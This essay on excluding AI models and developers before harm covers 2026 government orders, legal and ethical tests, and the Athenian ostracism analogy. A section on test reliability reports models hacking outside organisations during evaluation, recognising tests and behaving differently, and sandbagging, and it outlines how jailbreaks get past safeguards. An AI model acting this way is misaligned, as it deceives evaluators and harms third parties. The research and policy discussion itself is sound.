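# Excluding dangerous AI systems and developers before they cause harm: legitimacy and limits

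## What it means to exclude an AI system or developer before it does harm

In June 2026 the United States government twice restricted access to new AI models on security grounds. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut both down for every customer. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of partners at first, a request without precedent in the United States according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

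In both cases, as far as officials and the companies described it, the concern was what people might do with the models. Pre-emptive exclusion means barring or restricting an AI system, or the company that develops it, because of harm it might do but has not yet done. The practice is much older than AI, with quarantine the familiar example. In AI, it ranges from a company declining to release its own model to a government denying a foreign rival the chips to train one. To compare such measures, it helps to ask who excludes, what they exclude, how far the exclusion reaches and when in a model's life it comes.

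### Who excludes what, how far, and when

The June order came from a state, through its Commerce Department. Regulators have narrower mandates. Italy's data protection authority relied on privacy law when it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Developers also withhold their own products. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A group of states could act by treaty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without a certified system for overseeing the most advanced AI could not import the most advanced chips.

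These roles overlap. OpenAI itself restricted GPT-5.6, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the restriction to the government's request and adds that such a process should not become the "long-term default". A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may not feel free to refuse. A request can then exclude a system as effectively as an order, while leaving little for a court to review.

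An exclusion may target one model, as with GPT-5.6, or a company and everything it sells. In 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from the American market. An exclusion may also cover a whole class of systems, whoever makes them, as when the European Union's AI Act banned AI for social scoring. What the excluder has to show depends on the target. A case against one model is based on how that model behaves. A case against a company is based largely on whether its owners, and anyone else who can give it orders, can be trusted, so good test results for its current product may not resolve the concern. A ban on a class needs a general justification that also holds for systems nobody has built yet.

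Exclusions also vary in reach. At the narrow end, a single buyer refuses a product. The Pentagon, for example, flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude that product from its purchases. The Kaspersky ban applied only within the United States. The June order is harder to classify. On paper, it barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. But Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality, so a partial ban became a worldwide shutdown. The burden of an exclusion therefore depends on its effect as well as its wording.

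The earliest point at which an AI system or developer can be excluded is before training. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person who said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. Developers can also hold back before training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety work. The GPT-5.6 request came between training and release. The order against Fable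 5 came after release and amounted to a recall, the withdrawal of a model already on the market.

"Before release" and "before harm" used to mean roughly the same thing, but models can now do harm while they are still being tested. KTVU lists several intrusions in 2026 by models under test. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. A developer that withholds a model with such a record is partly responding to past damage. The decision is still pre-emptive with respect to the larger harm that a general release might bring, and that future harm, rather than the past damage, has to justify it.

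### Punishment, liability and ordinary safety rules

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Prosecutors can charge the criminal, and perhaps the developer if it broke a law. The hospital can sue for its losses. A safety rule might have required the developer to test for such uses before selling the model. Pre-emptive exclusion would have kept the model off the market, or denied this particular customer access to it, before the break-in.

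Exclusion, unlike punishment, does not require a past wrong. To punish someone, the state has to prove an act and usually a guilty state of mind, and the penalty should fit the offence. A developer can obey every law and still have its model barred because it did badly on a test. Exclusion is therefore easier to impose than a penalty, but harder to justify to a party that has done nothing to deserve the loss. Officials can also use it to punish a developer without calling it punishment. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without trial, and a company that Congress bars by name can argue that the ban is one.

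Liability leaves the activity lawful and makes someone pay for the damage. No official has to predict the damage, and a developer that expects to pay for it will take some care. But compensation requires a defendant with enough money, a cause that a court can trace, and a loss that money can repair. All three conditions could easily fail if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

Ordinary safety rules are harder to separate from exclusion, because some also keep products off the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that oversees the safety of American aviation. The most capable models would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short. Under such a scheme, an aircraft maker knows the standard in advance, faces the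 same standard as its competitors, and can resubmit a failed design after improving it. Lawyers call this kind of rule prior authorisation, or licensing, because nobody may operate without approval. It singles out no one until the authority refuses someone. That refusal is a pre-emptive exclusion, but the applicant can still gain approval by meeting the published standard.

The useful distinction is whether the excluded party could return by meeting a known condition. Belfield's version of licensing would allow this. If tests did not show a model to be acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger protections or further training before authorising it. By Anthropic's account, the June letter gave no specific details of the danger, so the company had no defined fault to repair.

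### Judging a model from tests

Most of these disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Belfield defines them more narrowly, as the largest models yet by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) that may also pose serious risks to national security. When he wrote in September 2024, the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny was 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), about five times his figure for GPT-4. The case for excluding a given model changes as the frontier advances, because several models may be able to do next year what only one can do this year.

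Regulators turned to compute because they can measure it in advance. Belfield would prefer to regulate by capability, but he notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. That is too late if the capability can do serious harm or if someone can steal the model in the meantime. But compute is a rough proxy, since a huge training run may produce a harmless model and a smaller run a dangerous one. Excluding a system before training therefore relies on weaker evidence than excluding it at any later stage. Belfield concedes that there would be much less reason for his proposals if better algorithms weakened the link between compute and capability.

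Once a model exists, testers can examine it directly. They have to test what it can do and, separately, how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. OpenAI describes several layers of them for GPT-5.6. The model is trained to refuse prohibited requests. Other programs check its output as it appears and can pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation. Suspicious activity can trigger a review of the whole account, and only selected users get access to the most sensitive capabilities. A model with strong safeguards can still have dangerous capabilities. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, based on Anthropic's description, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has certain safeguards removed and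 is available to fewer users.

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which bypass the safeguards very broadly. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a regulator that excluded every model with a known jailbreak would exclude every model. The better measure is added risk, meaning how much more the jailbreak lets people do, and how much more easily, than other available tools. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument while its own model was under an order, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

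Outsiders have trouble judging such evidence. Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The head of the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They extracted malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, their jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps with software tools. Both statements can be true, but a reader cannot tell how close the safeguards were to failing without seeing the methods and outputs.

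A test that finds a danger is stronger evidence than a test that finds none. In OpenAI's trials on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a chip widely used for AI. It still warns that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-step attack and real-world use. Since no developer can prove its model safe, whether a model is excluded depends heavily on who has to prove what, and to what standard.

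For models released with open weights, the tests before release are also the last chance to act. Weights are the numerical settings that a model learns in training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. A developer that lets anyone download them cannot recall the copies. The download does not include the filters on the developer's servers, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A state may still forbid companies to use such a model, but copies stay in circulation.

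### Two questions and seven tests

Whether an exclusion is justified in substance depends on how grave and how likely the danger is, and whether a milder measure would have contained it. Whether the right body made the decision, and made it fairly, is a separate question. Anthropic separates the two in its statement on the June order. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, but denies that the order followed such a process. It also denies that a narrow jailbreak was reason enough for a recall.

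Proper procedure matters more when the public cannot check whether a decision is correct. The evidence about AI models is technical, often confidential, and partly a forecast. A power to bar a named company on such evidence could also be used to favour a rival or silence a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from legitimate use. Proper procedure still does not guarantee a correct decision, nor is it always needed for one. A careful tribunal may ban a harmless product, and an official with no legal power and only a hunch may happen to prevent a catastrophe.

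Seven tests cover both questions. Most are familiar from administrative law, the law on how officials may use their powers.

1. Legal basis. A law in force gives the deciding body the power to make this exclusion; a power written for some other purpose is weaker ground.
2. A stated ground. The body tells the excluded party what danger it has in mind, precisely enough for that party to answer the charge or repair the fault.
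3. Evidence that can be checked. Someone independent of both sides can examine the facts and repeat the tests, in confidence if publication would itself be dangerous.
4. Necessity and proportionality. No less restrictive measure would reduce the danger enough, and the burden on everyone affected, including harmless customers, does not exceed the danger averted.
5. Equal treatment of similar systems. Models with similar capabilities and safeguards face the same measure, whoever makes them.
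6. A hearing and independent review. The excluded party can put its case, and a court or another outside body can overturn the decision. In an emergency the hearing may come after the exclusion, provided that it comes soon.
7. A time limit with a way back. The exclusion ends or comes up for renewal on a known date, and the excluded party knows what would end it sooner.

Full disclosure, a hearing and equal treatment can conflict with preventing harm or limiting the burden of exclusion. A full account of a jailbreak would let the developer fix it but also teach others to use it. A hearing takes time, during which someone may steal the weights or misuse the model. Equal treatment can lead a government to exclude more models, which removes suspicion of favouritism but raises the total burden.

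The tests only partly apply to a developer's own decisions. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It needed no statute, and nobody had a right to a hearing about a product the company had never offered. But customers who have already built their work on a model have a fair claim to notice and reasons if they lose it, whether a government or the developer cuts them off.

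## The arguments for acting before harm, and where they fail

Governments routinely restrict people who have done nothing wrong. They quarantine travellers, bar some people with epilepsy from driving and keep untested drugs off the market. The arguments for such restrictions come from economics, environmental law and moral philosophy, and most predate modern AI. The simplest weighs the harm an exclusion would prevent against the losses it would cause.

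### Expected harm

Let p be the probability that a model causes some serious harm if nobody acts, and H the size of that harm. Let e be the share of the risk that exclusion would remove, and C the cost of exclusion, including the good that the model would have done for its users. The argument runs:

1. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × H.
2. Exclusion removes the share e of that loss, so it averts p × e × H.
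3. Exclusion costs C.
4. Officials should take a measure when it averts more expected loss than it costs.
5. So they should exclude the model when p × e × H exceeds C.

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion, exclusion would cost $2 billion, and exclusion would halve the risk. The inequality then holds only if p exceeds 4%. Now suppose that rivals already offer the same capability, so most attackers would switch products and e falls to 0.05. Then p must exceed 40%, ten times the earlier threshold, even though the model is just as capable as before. This is why Anthropic and its critics argued about whether Fable 5 added any risk to what other tools already posed.

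The inequality compares exclusion with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative, and the necessity test also requires a comparison with less restrictive measures. Suppose that releasing the model only to vetted customers would remove 40% of the risk and cost $200 million, while full exclusion would remove a further 10% of the original risk and cost a further $1.8 billion. The restricted release is worth its cost once p exceeds 0.5%, but full exclusion is better than the restricted release only if p exceeds 18%. Between those figures, officials who bar the model have chosen the wrong measure, even if barring it would be better than doing nothing.

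A developer could make the same calculation, but its interests would distort the answer, because it would lose sales by withholding a system while others would bear most of the harm from its release. *Radical Optionality* adds that competitive pressure to move quickly can lead companies to underinvest in safety.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He asks how likely AI is to produce horrific harm within 50 years, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

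Officials can sometimes avoid choosing by using break-even analysis. They work out how likely or how large a benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then ask whether the truth is plausibly above that point. In Sunstein's example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie. Likewise, evidence that p lay between 5% and 30% would clear the 4% threshold. But the method gives no answer when the range includes the threshold, as it does in one of Sunstein's examples of manageable uncertainty, a risk of catastrophe between 1% and 5%. Officials could delay until they learn more, but delay has drawbacks too, and with AI its effects depend heavily on whether the public can use the model in the meantime.

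The argument also becomes too easy to satisfy when the imagined harm is enormous. If H rises from $100 billion to $100 trillion and the rest of the first set of numbers stays the same, p need only exceed 0.004%, and almost any story about catastrophe would pass. Someone therefore has to check that the story is credible before applying the formula.

### Precaution

Precautionary reasoning lets officials act without an estimate of p. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes. Under this form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, which removes one excuse for inaction but leaves officials to decide which measures are worth taking.

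A conference of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists adopted the strong form of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Under this version, if the evidence that an activity might cause serious harm passes a low threshold of plausibility, the activity should not go ahead until its proponent has shown that it is safe. The reasoning is that wrongly allowing a harmful activity is worse than wrongly forbidding a harmless one. This version would exclude all frontier models, since no existing test can prove one safe.

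Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong form, because restrictions also create risks. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may make it expensive enough that people turn to private wells that contain more arsenic. The expense of regulation may also lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that $200 million of regulatory cost could lead to as many as 30 deaths. A regulator that took the strong principle literally could therefore neither act nor refrain from acting, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it "literally paralyzing". Similarly, barring an AI model that finds software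 flaws would keep it from criminals, but also from the people who repair those flaws.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower kind of precaution, which Sunstein describes. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to take B. This choice follows the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner takes three conditions for using the rule from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains forgone, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic. An article in Lawfare applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, it is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and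 benefits.

The weak point is the condition about gains. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Where the gains are small, maximin is right but almost trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove a chance of disaster. Where they are large, it can give absurd results. In his example, maximin would ban a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, both relative to a ban. He also observes that two earlier candidates for the rule, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date as examples.

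In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) reserves precaution for special cases. He argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, and that possible catastrophes warrant special precautions against the worst case. This argument fits the release of open weights well, since a developer can still release them after a delay but can't recall them after release. It is weaker for a model that the developer can still switch off, unless the harm would be irreversible before anyone noticed it, as when a model helps someone start an epidemic.

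### Quarantine

Neither argument explains why a party that has done nothing wrong should bear the burden of other people's safety. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have an answer, developed for criminal justice. They deny that anyone has the sort of free will that would make punishment deserved. But they argue that the state may confine a dangerous offender for the same reason it may quarantine the carrier of a deadly disease. People may defend themselves and others against a serious threat even when the person who poses it is blameless, as the carrier is, so the state may restrain the carrier as far as safety requires.

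One can accept this without sharing their view of free will. A developer that has obeyed every law may still have built something dangerous, and its innocence alone does not settle whether the public must accept the danger.

But innocence does limit what officials may do. A carrier who deserves no suffering should face no more hardship than protecting others requires. The state owes that person decent conditions, treatment if any exists, and release once the danger has passed. An excluded developer would have similar claims. Officials should tell it what they found, retest the model promptly after a repair, avoid labeling the company a wrongdoer, and not restrict its harmless products. The June letter, as Anthropic described it, fell short of these standards.

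Farina, Lavazza and Levin object in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model* that dangerous individuals are hard to identify reliably, so decisions to confine them would have to rest on probabilities. Doctors can usually test for an infection, but nobody has a comparable test for future crimes. The quarantine model also seems to allow the state to lock up people who have committed no offence, which many critics find intolerable. These worries matter less for software, because keeping a product off the market is a much milder restriction than imprisoning someone.

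Duration is a bigger problem. An infection usually ends on its own, but a model's capabilities do not fade with time, so an exclusion that lasts until the model stops being capable could last forever. The circumstances can change, however. The developer may strengthen its safeguards, software companies may fix the flaws that the model could exploit, or a rival may release an equally capable model. An exclusion order based on quarantine would specify which of these changes would end it.

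### Compensation

Quarantine protects the public by placing a burden on the carrier. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the people protected by such restrictions should partly compensate the people restricted. He was defending a minimal state and had to explain how it could forbid merely risky acts without violating anyone's rights.

Nozick's argument starts from activities that might harm others but usually do not. If a community allowed all of them and made people pay for any damage afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and some of those responsible could never pay. If it forbade all of them, many people who would never have hurt anyone would lose ordinary freedoms. It may therefore forbid an activity that is too risky, provided that it compensates those whom the ban disadvantages. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might never have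 had an accident. Those who keep him off the road for their own safety should help with his extra travel costs. People who stop someone from playing Russian roulette on strangers owe him nothing, because giving that up is no real disadvantage.

With AI, the clearest claims to compensation would belong to customers who built their work on a model and suddenly lost access to it. They did not help create the danger and may have to rebuild at short notice. A small company whose only product is the excluded model also has a good claim. A large developer that keeps selling its other models has a weaker one, since Nozick's principle covers serious disadvantage and does not guarantee expected profits. Compensation would also improve the decision, because a ministry that had to pay part of C would have a reason to estimate it carefully and to look for something cheaper than a shutdown.

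Critics ask why the community should pay if it has a right to forbid the activity, and how payment could create that right if it has none. Nozick answered that a right to forbid can depend on paying. This is coherent, but it is hard to say why only some prohibitions should require payment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he never responded to the extensive criticism of the book's views.

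Payments could also reward companies for building dangerous systems, and a government short of money might hesitate to stop a real threat. Limiting payment to customers' transition costs, and to developers that followed the published rules, would solve most of the first problem, and paying after the exclusion has begun would solve much of the second.

### Preventive justice and false alarms

Long experience of restricting people because of what they might do has made many criminal lawyers wary of the practice. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examined such measures, from the detention of offenders thought to be dangerous to counter-terrorism orders. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but preventive measures can be as harsh as punishment while offering fewer protections than a criminal trial. Predictions about individuals are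 often wrong, and the state should ordinarily presume that people are harmless. Officials should therefore have to justify a preventive restriction with evidence, choose the least restrictive adequate measure, and submit to independent review.

The presumption of harmlessness is weaker for a developer than for a person facing prison, because a company cannot be imprisoned and businesses accept licensing as a normal condition of selling medicines or flying passengers. The point about wrong predictions applies equally to both.

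Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. Of the 11.6 flagged models, only about 16% are dangerous. A regulator that barred every flagged model would be wrong about five times in six, despite using a test that sounds rather good. (These figures, too, are only illustrative.)

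Most of the false alarms arise because dangerous models are rare in this example. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, about 69% of the flagged models would be. Adding a second test would also help. At the original rate, if the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 62% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. Independence is a large assumption, since both tests may well be wrong about the same models.

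Expected harm can justify exclusion even when most alarms are false. With the 4% threshold, a 16% chance of danger is enough if every dangerous model would cause the $100 billion harm. If only one in ten would, the probability of that harm falls to about 1.6%, and exclusion costs more than it averts. When rivals offer the same capability and the threshold is 40%, one failed test is not enough in either case. An excluded developer also has a strong claim to a retest by someone else, because its model is probably safe.

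### How reliable the tests are

Nobody knows how often frontier models are wrongly judged dangerous or wrongly judged safe, because researchers would need a set of models already known to be one or the other to measure this. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to expect both kinds of mistake.

One reason is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

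OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased that awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

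A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a regulator relying on this method would have had false alarms.

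The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A clean result also depends partly on when the testers had to stop. The British testers who attacked Fable 5 got further after two more days of access.

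All this weakens the evidence from a clean test result more than from an alarming one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the capability, whether or not it recognized the test. But the result doesn't show how often the model would do the same for a real user, so a regulator that treats every alarming transcript as a prediction of real use will exclude too much.

### Whether to judge the model, its use or the company

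A regulator that distrusts tests of the model could look instead at how people use it. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favours rules for specific applications over general ones. A ban on a harmful use leaves everyone else free to use the model, and officials do not have to predict everything a general-purpose system might do.

The speed and scale of crimes involving AI make it hard to rely only on enforcement after the fact. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If rules covered only how AI is used, the police would have to pursue each fraud after it happened, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball still expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing crimes that involve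 AI, but argues that it is not enough.

Some dangers are also beyond users' control. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive people would form during training, and that users, who might be its victims, could rarely detect it. Rules on use are not necessarily lighter, either. A bill that Texas considered in 2025 might have required a small business that advertised a job on social media to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm.

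Rules that apply to models address the danger earlier, but lawmakers have to specify which models they cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it almost certainly fell below the threshold, because much of its ability came from computing power used while answering questions. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds the same weakness in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo expects officials to rely heavily on the compute threshold in practice,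 since they cannot evaluate every model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if laws named dangerous properties instead of a quantity of computing, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Exclusion would strengthen that reason, because a company that expects to lose its product for reporting an alarming result will be tempted to run fewer tests. Governments depend on those tests for much of what they know about these systems.

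They would rather regulate the company. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare such a developer to a bank, whose products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. A drug, by contrast, rarely changes after it leaves the factory. A company's controls also matter for dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. Someone may steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee may sabotage a safety system. A developer may also combine two models that are tolerable separately, one that can act on its own and a weaker one that knows how to make a biological weapon.

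A spending threshold will miss a dangerous developer that spends little. Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier if progress depended less on enormous training runs. That prediction rested partly on reports in early 2025 that such runs were producing smaller gains, which other researchers disputed at the time. But a company could also stay far below $1 billion by adapting someone else's open weights.

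Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a way to decide who must follow the rules, but they leave open how strict the rules should be. Barring a company from the market would go much further than their proposal. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group ARI, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. If that is true, it is a good reason for inspections and binding standards. It is a much weaker reason for expulsion, because it would apply to all three companies and because expelling any of them would also remove products that nobody considers dangerous. To justify expelling a company, a government needs evidence that the company would misuse its position or obey someone who would, and that supervision could not stop it.

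## Ostracism and exile in Athens, and how far the comparison holds

For about seventy years in the fifth century BC, the citizens of Athens could send a politician away for ten years without accusing him of anything. The procedure was called ostracism, after the *ostraka*, the pieces of broken pottery on which voters wrote his name. Unlike Athenian voters, a modern government that expelled an AI company would have to give some reason for distrusting it. No scholarly work appears to have compared ostracism with the exclusion of AI companies or systems, so the comparison made here deserves less confidence than the history.

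### How an ostracism worked

Athens divided its official year into ten parts. In the sixth, around January, the citizens' Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody brought charges or nominated candidates, as Kuokkanen explains in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens*. If a majority voted yes, the city scheduled a second vote for around March. Politicians used the weeks in between for propaganda, according to the University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens*.

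The Athenian historian Philochorus gives the fullest ancient description of the second vote, available in translation from California State University, Northridge (CSUN). Officials fenced off part of the Agora, the city's central square, and left ten entrances, which citizens used according to their tribe. Each voter brought a potsherd with a name scratched on it and handed it in face down. Officials checked that he was entitled to vote and did so only once. Then they counted the votes, and the man with the most had to leave the city.

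An ostracized man got no hearing at any stage of the procedure, and he had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving. He left without his family but kept his property and the income from it, and he could resume his place in public life when he came back.

Ancient writers disagree about what the threshold of 6,000 votes applied to. Philochorus wrote that a man was exiled only if 6,000 votes were cast against him. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, wrote that 6,000 was the minimum total, whoever the votes named, and the University of Giessen researchers think that such a quorum probably applied. If five men had divided 6,000 votes almost evenly, one of them could have been exiled on 1,201 votes under Plutarch's rule, but nobody would have been exiled under Philochorus's.

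Athenians used ostracism sparingly. Kuokkanen puts the number of ostracisms between 488/7 and about 415 BC at nine to fifteen, so most years passed without one. Athenians also ended some exiles early, and in 481/0 they recalled everyone they had ostracised. According to one of the ancient historians in the CSUN collection, Cimon, a general exiled in 461, returned within five years because Athens was at war with Sparta and wanted him to negotiate peace.

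### Aristides and Hyperbolus

According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, an ancient work attributed to Aristotle and excerpted by CSUN, the Athenians introduced ostracism because Peisistratus had been a popular leader and general before he made himself tyrant, and they wanted to stop anyone else from doing the same. For three years they exiled friends of the tyrant's family. In the fourth they exiled Xanthippus, who had no connection with the tyranny, and after that they removed others who seemed too powerful. Voters never had to give a reason, so nothing in the procedure could stop them from extending the use of ostracism in this way.

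Around 482 BC the Athenians exiled Aristides, a politician known as "the Just". His rival Themistocles had spread a story that Aristides, by settling disputes privately, had done away with the courts and made himself a monarch in all but name. In Plutarch's account, the voters envied his reputation and called their envy a fear of tyranny. On the day of the vote, a man who could not write handed Aristides his potsherd without recognising him and asked him to write "Aristides" on it. Aristides asked what harm Aristides had done him. The man said none, but he was "tired of hearing him everywhere called 'The Just.'" Aristides wrote his own name and gave the sherd back.

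Plutarch lived more than five centuries later and reported the exchange as hearsay, so it may never have happened. The University of Giessen account gives a less personal explanation, treating the ostracism as the settlement of a dispute between Aristides and Themistocles over whether to build a fleet against Persia. On this view, the voters chose a policy by exiling its opponent. The policy may well have been right, since the fleet later defeated the Persians at Salamis, but that would not make Aristides a danger to the city.

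Aristides' recall complicates the idea that exile removes a threat, because excluding him gave Athens a new reason to fear him. Plutarch wrote that as the Persian army marched south, the Athenians brought the exiles home mainly because they were afraid that Aristides would join the enemy and win other citizens over. He had in fact been urging the Greeks to fight.

Hyperbolus was the last man ostracized, sometime between 417 and 415 BC. Two much more powerful politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, were feuding, and people expected the vote to remove one of them. Hyperbolus encouraged the quarrel, hoping to compete with whichever man remained. According to Plutarch's *Life of Nicias*, the two rivals noticed this, secretly combined their followings and turned the vote on Hyperbolus. The details are uncertain, and Plutarch's *Life of Alcibiades* mentions another version in which Alcibiades made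 the deal with a third politician, Phaeax.

Ancient writers agree that Hyperbolus was the wrong sort of target. Thucydides wrote in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the Athenians ostracised him because he was a villain and a disgrace to the city, not because they feared his power. According to Plutarch, the public found the result funny at first but later felt that it had degraded ostracism. Athens never used ostracism again, though it did not formally abolish it.

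### What the potsherds show

Archaeologists have found more than 10,500 ostraka, about 9,000 of them in the German excavation of the Kerameikos district. Most of those 9,000 come from a single filled-in river channel and date from the vote of 471. Ostraka are evidence from the time of the votes, unlike Plutarch's stories.

Only a small share of the sherds carry any comment. Kuokkanen discusses several against Megacles, an aristocrat whom the Athenians exiled in 487/6 and probably again around 470. One voter called him "silver-loving". Several objected to his horse breeding, a rich man's pursuit, and two to his "new hair". The complaint about his hair may have been political, since Herodotus described an earlier would-be tyrant as growing his hair long, or the hair may simply have annoyed people. One sherd insults Themistocles with a crude sexual term. Many of those from 471 associate a certain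 Callias, otherwise unknown to historians, with the Persians. Because there was no charge to answer, a target could not know which complaints he needed to rebut.

Other sherds suggest organised campaigns. The archaeologist Oscar Broneer found 191 in a well on the north slope of the Acropolis, almost all naming Themistocles, according to Zero Books Online's description of the excavation catalogue *Athenian Agora XXV*. Most were the bases of drinking cups (Dickinson College Commentaries). Damen (2022), in the university teaching notes *HIST 1100*, suggests that opponents of Themistocles prepared sherds for voters, ran out of supporters and threw the rest away.

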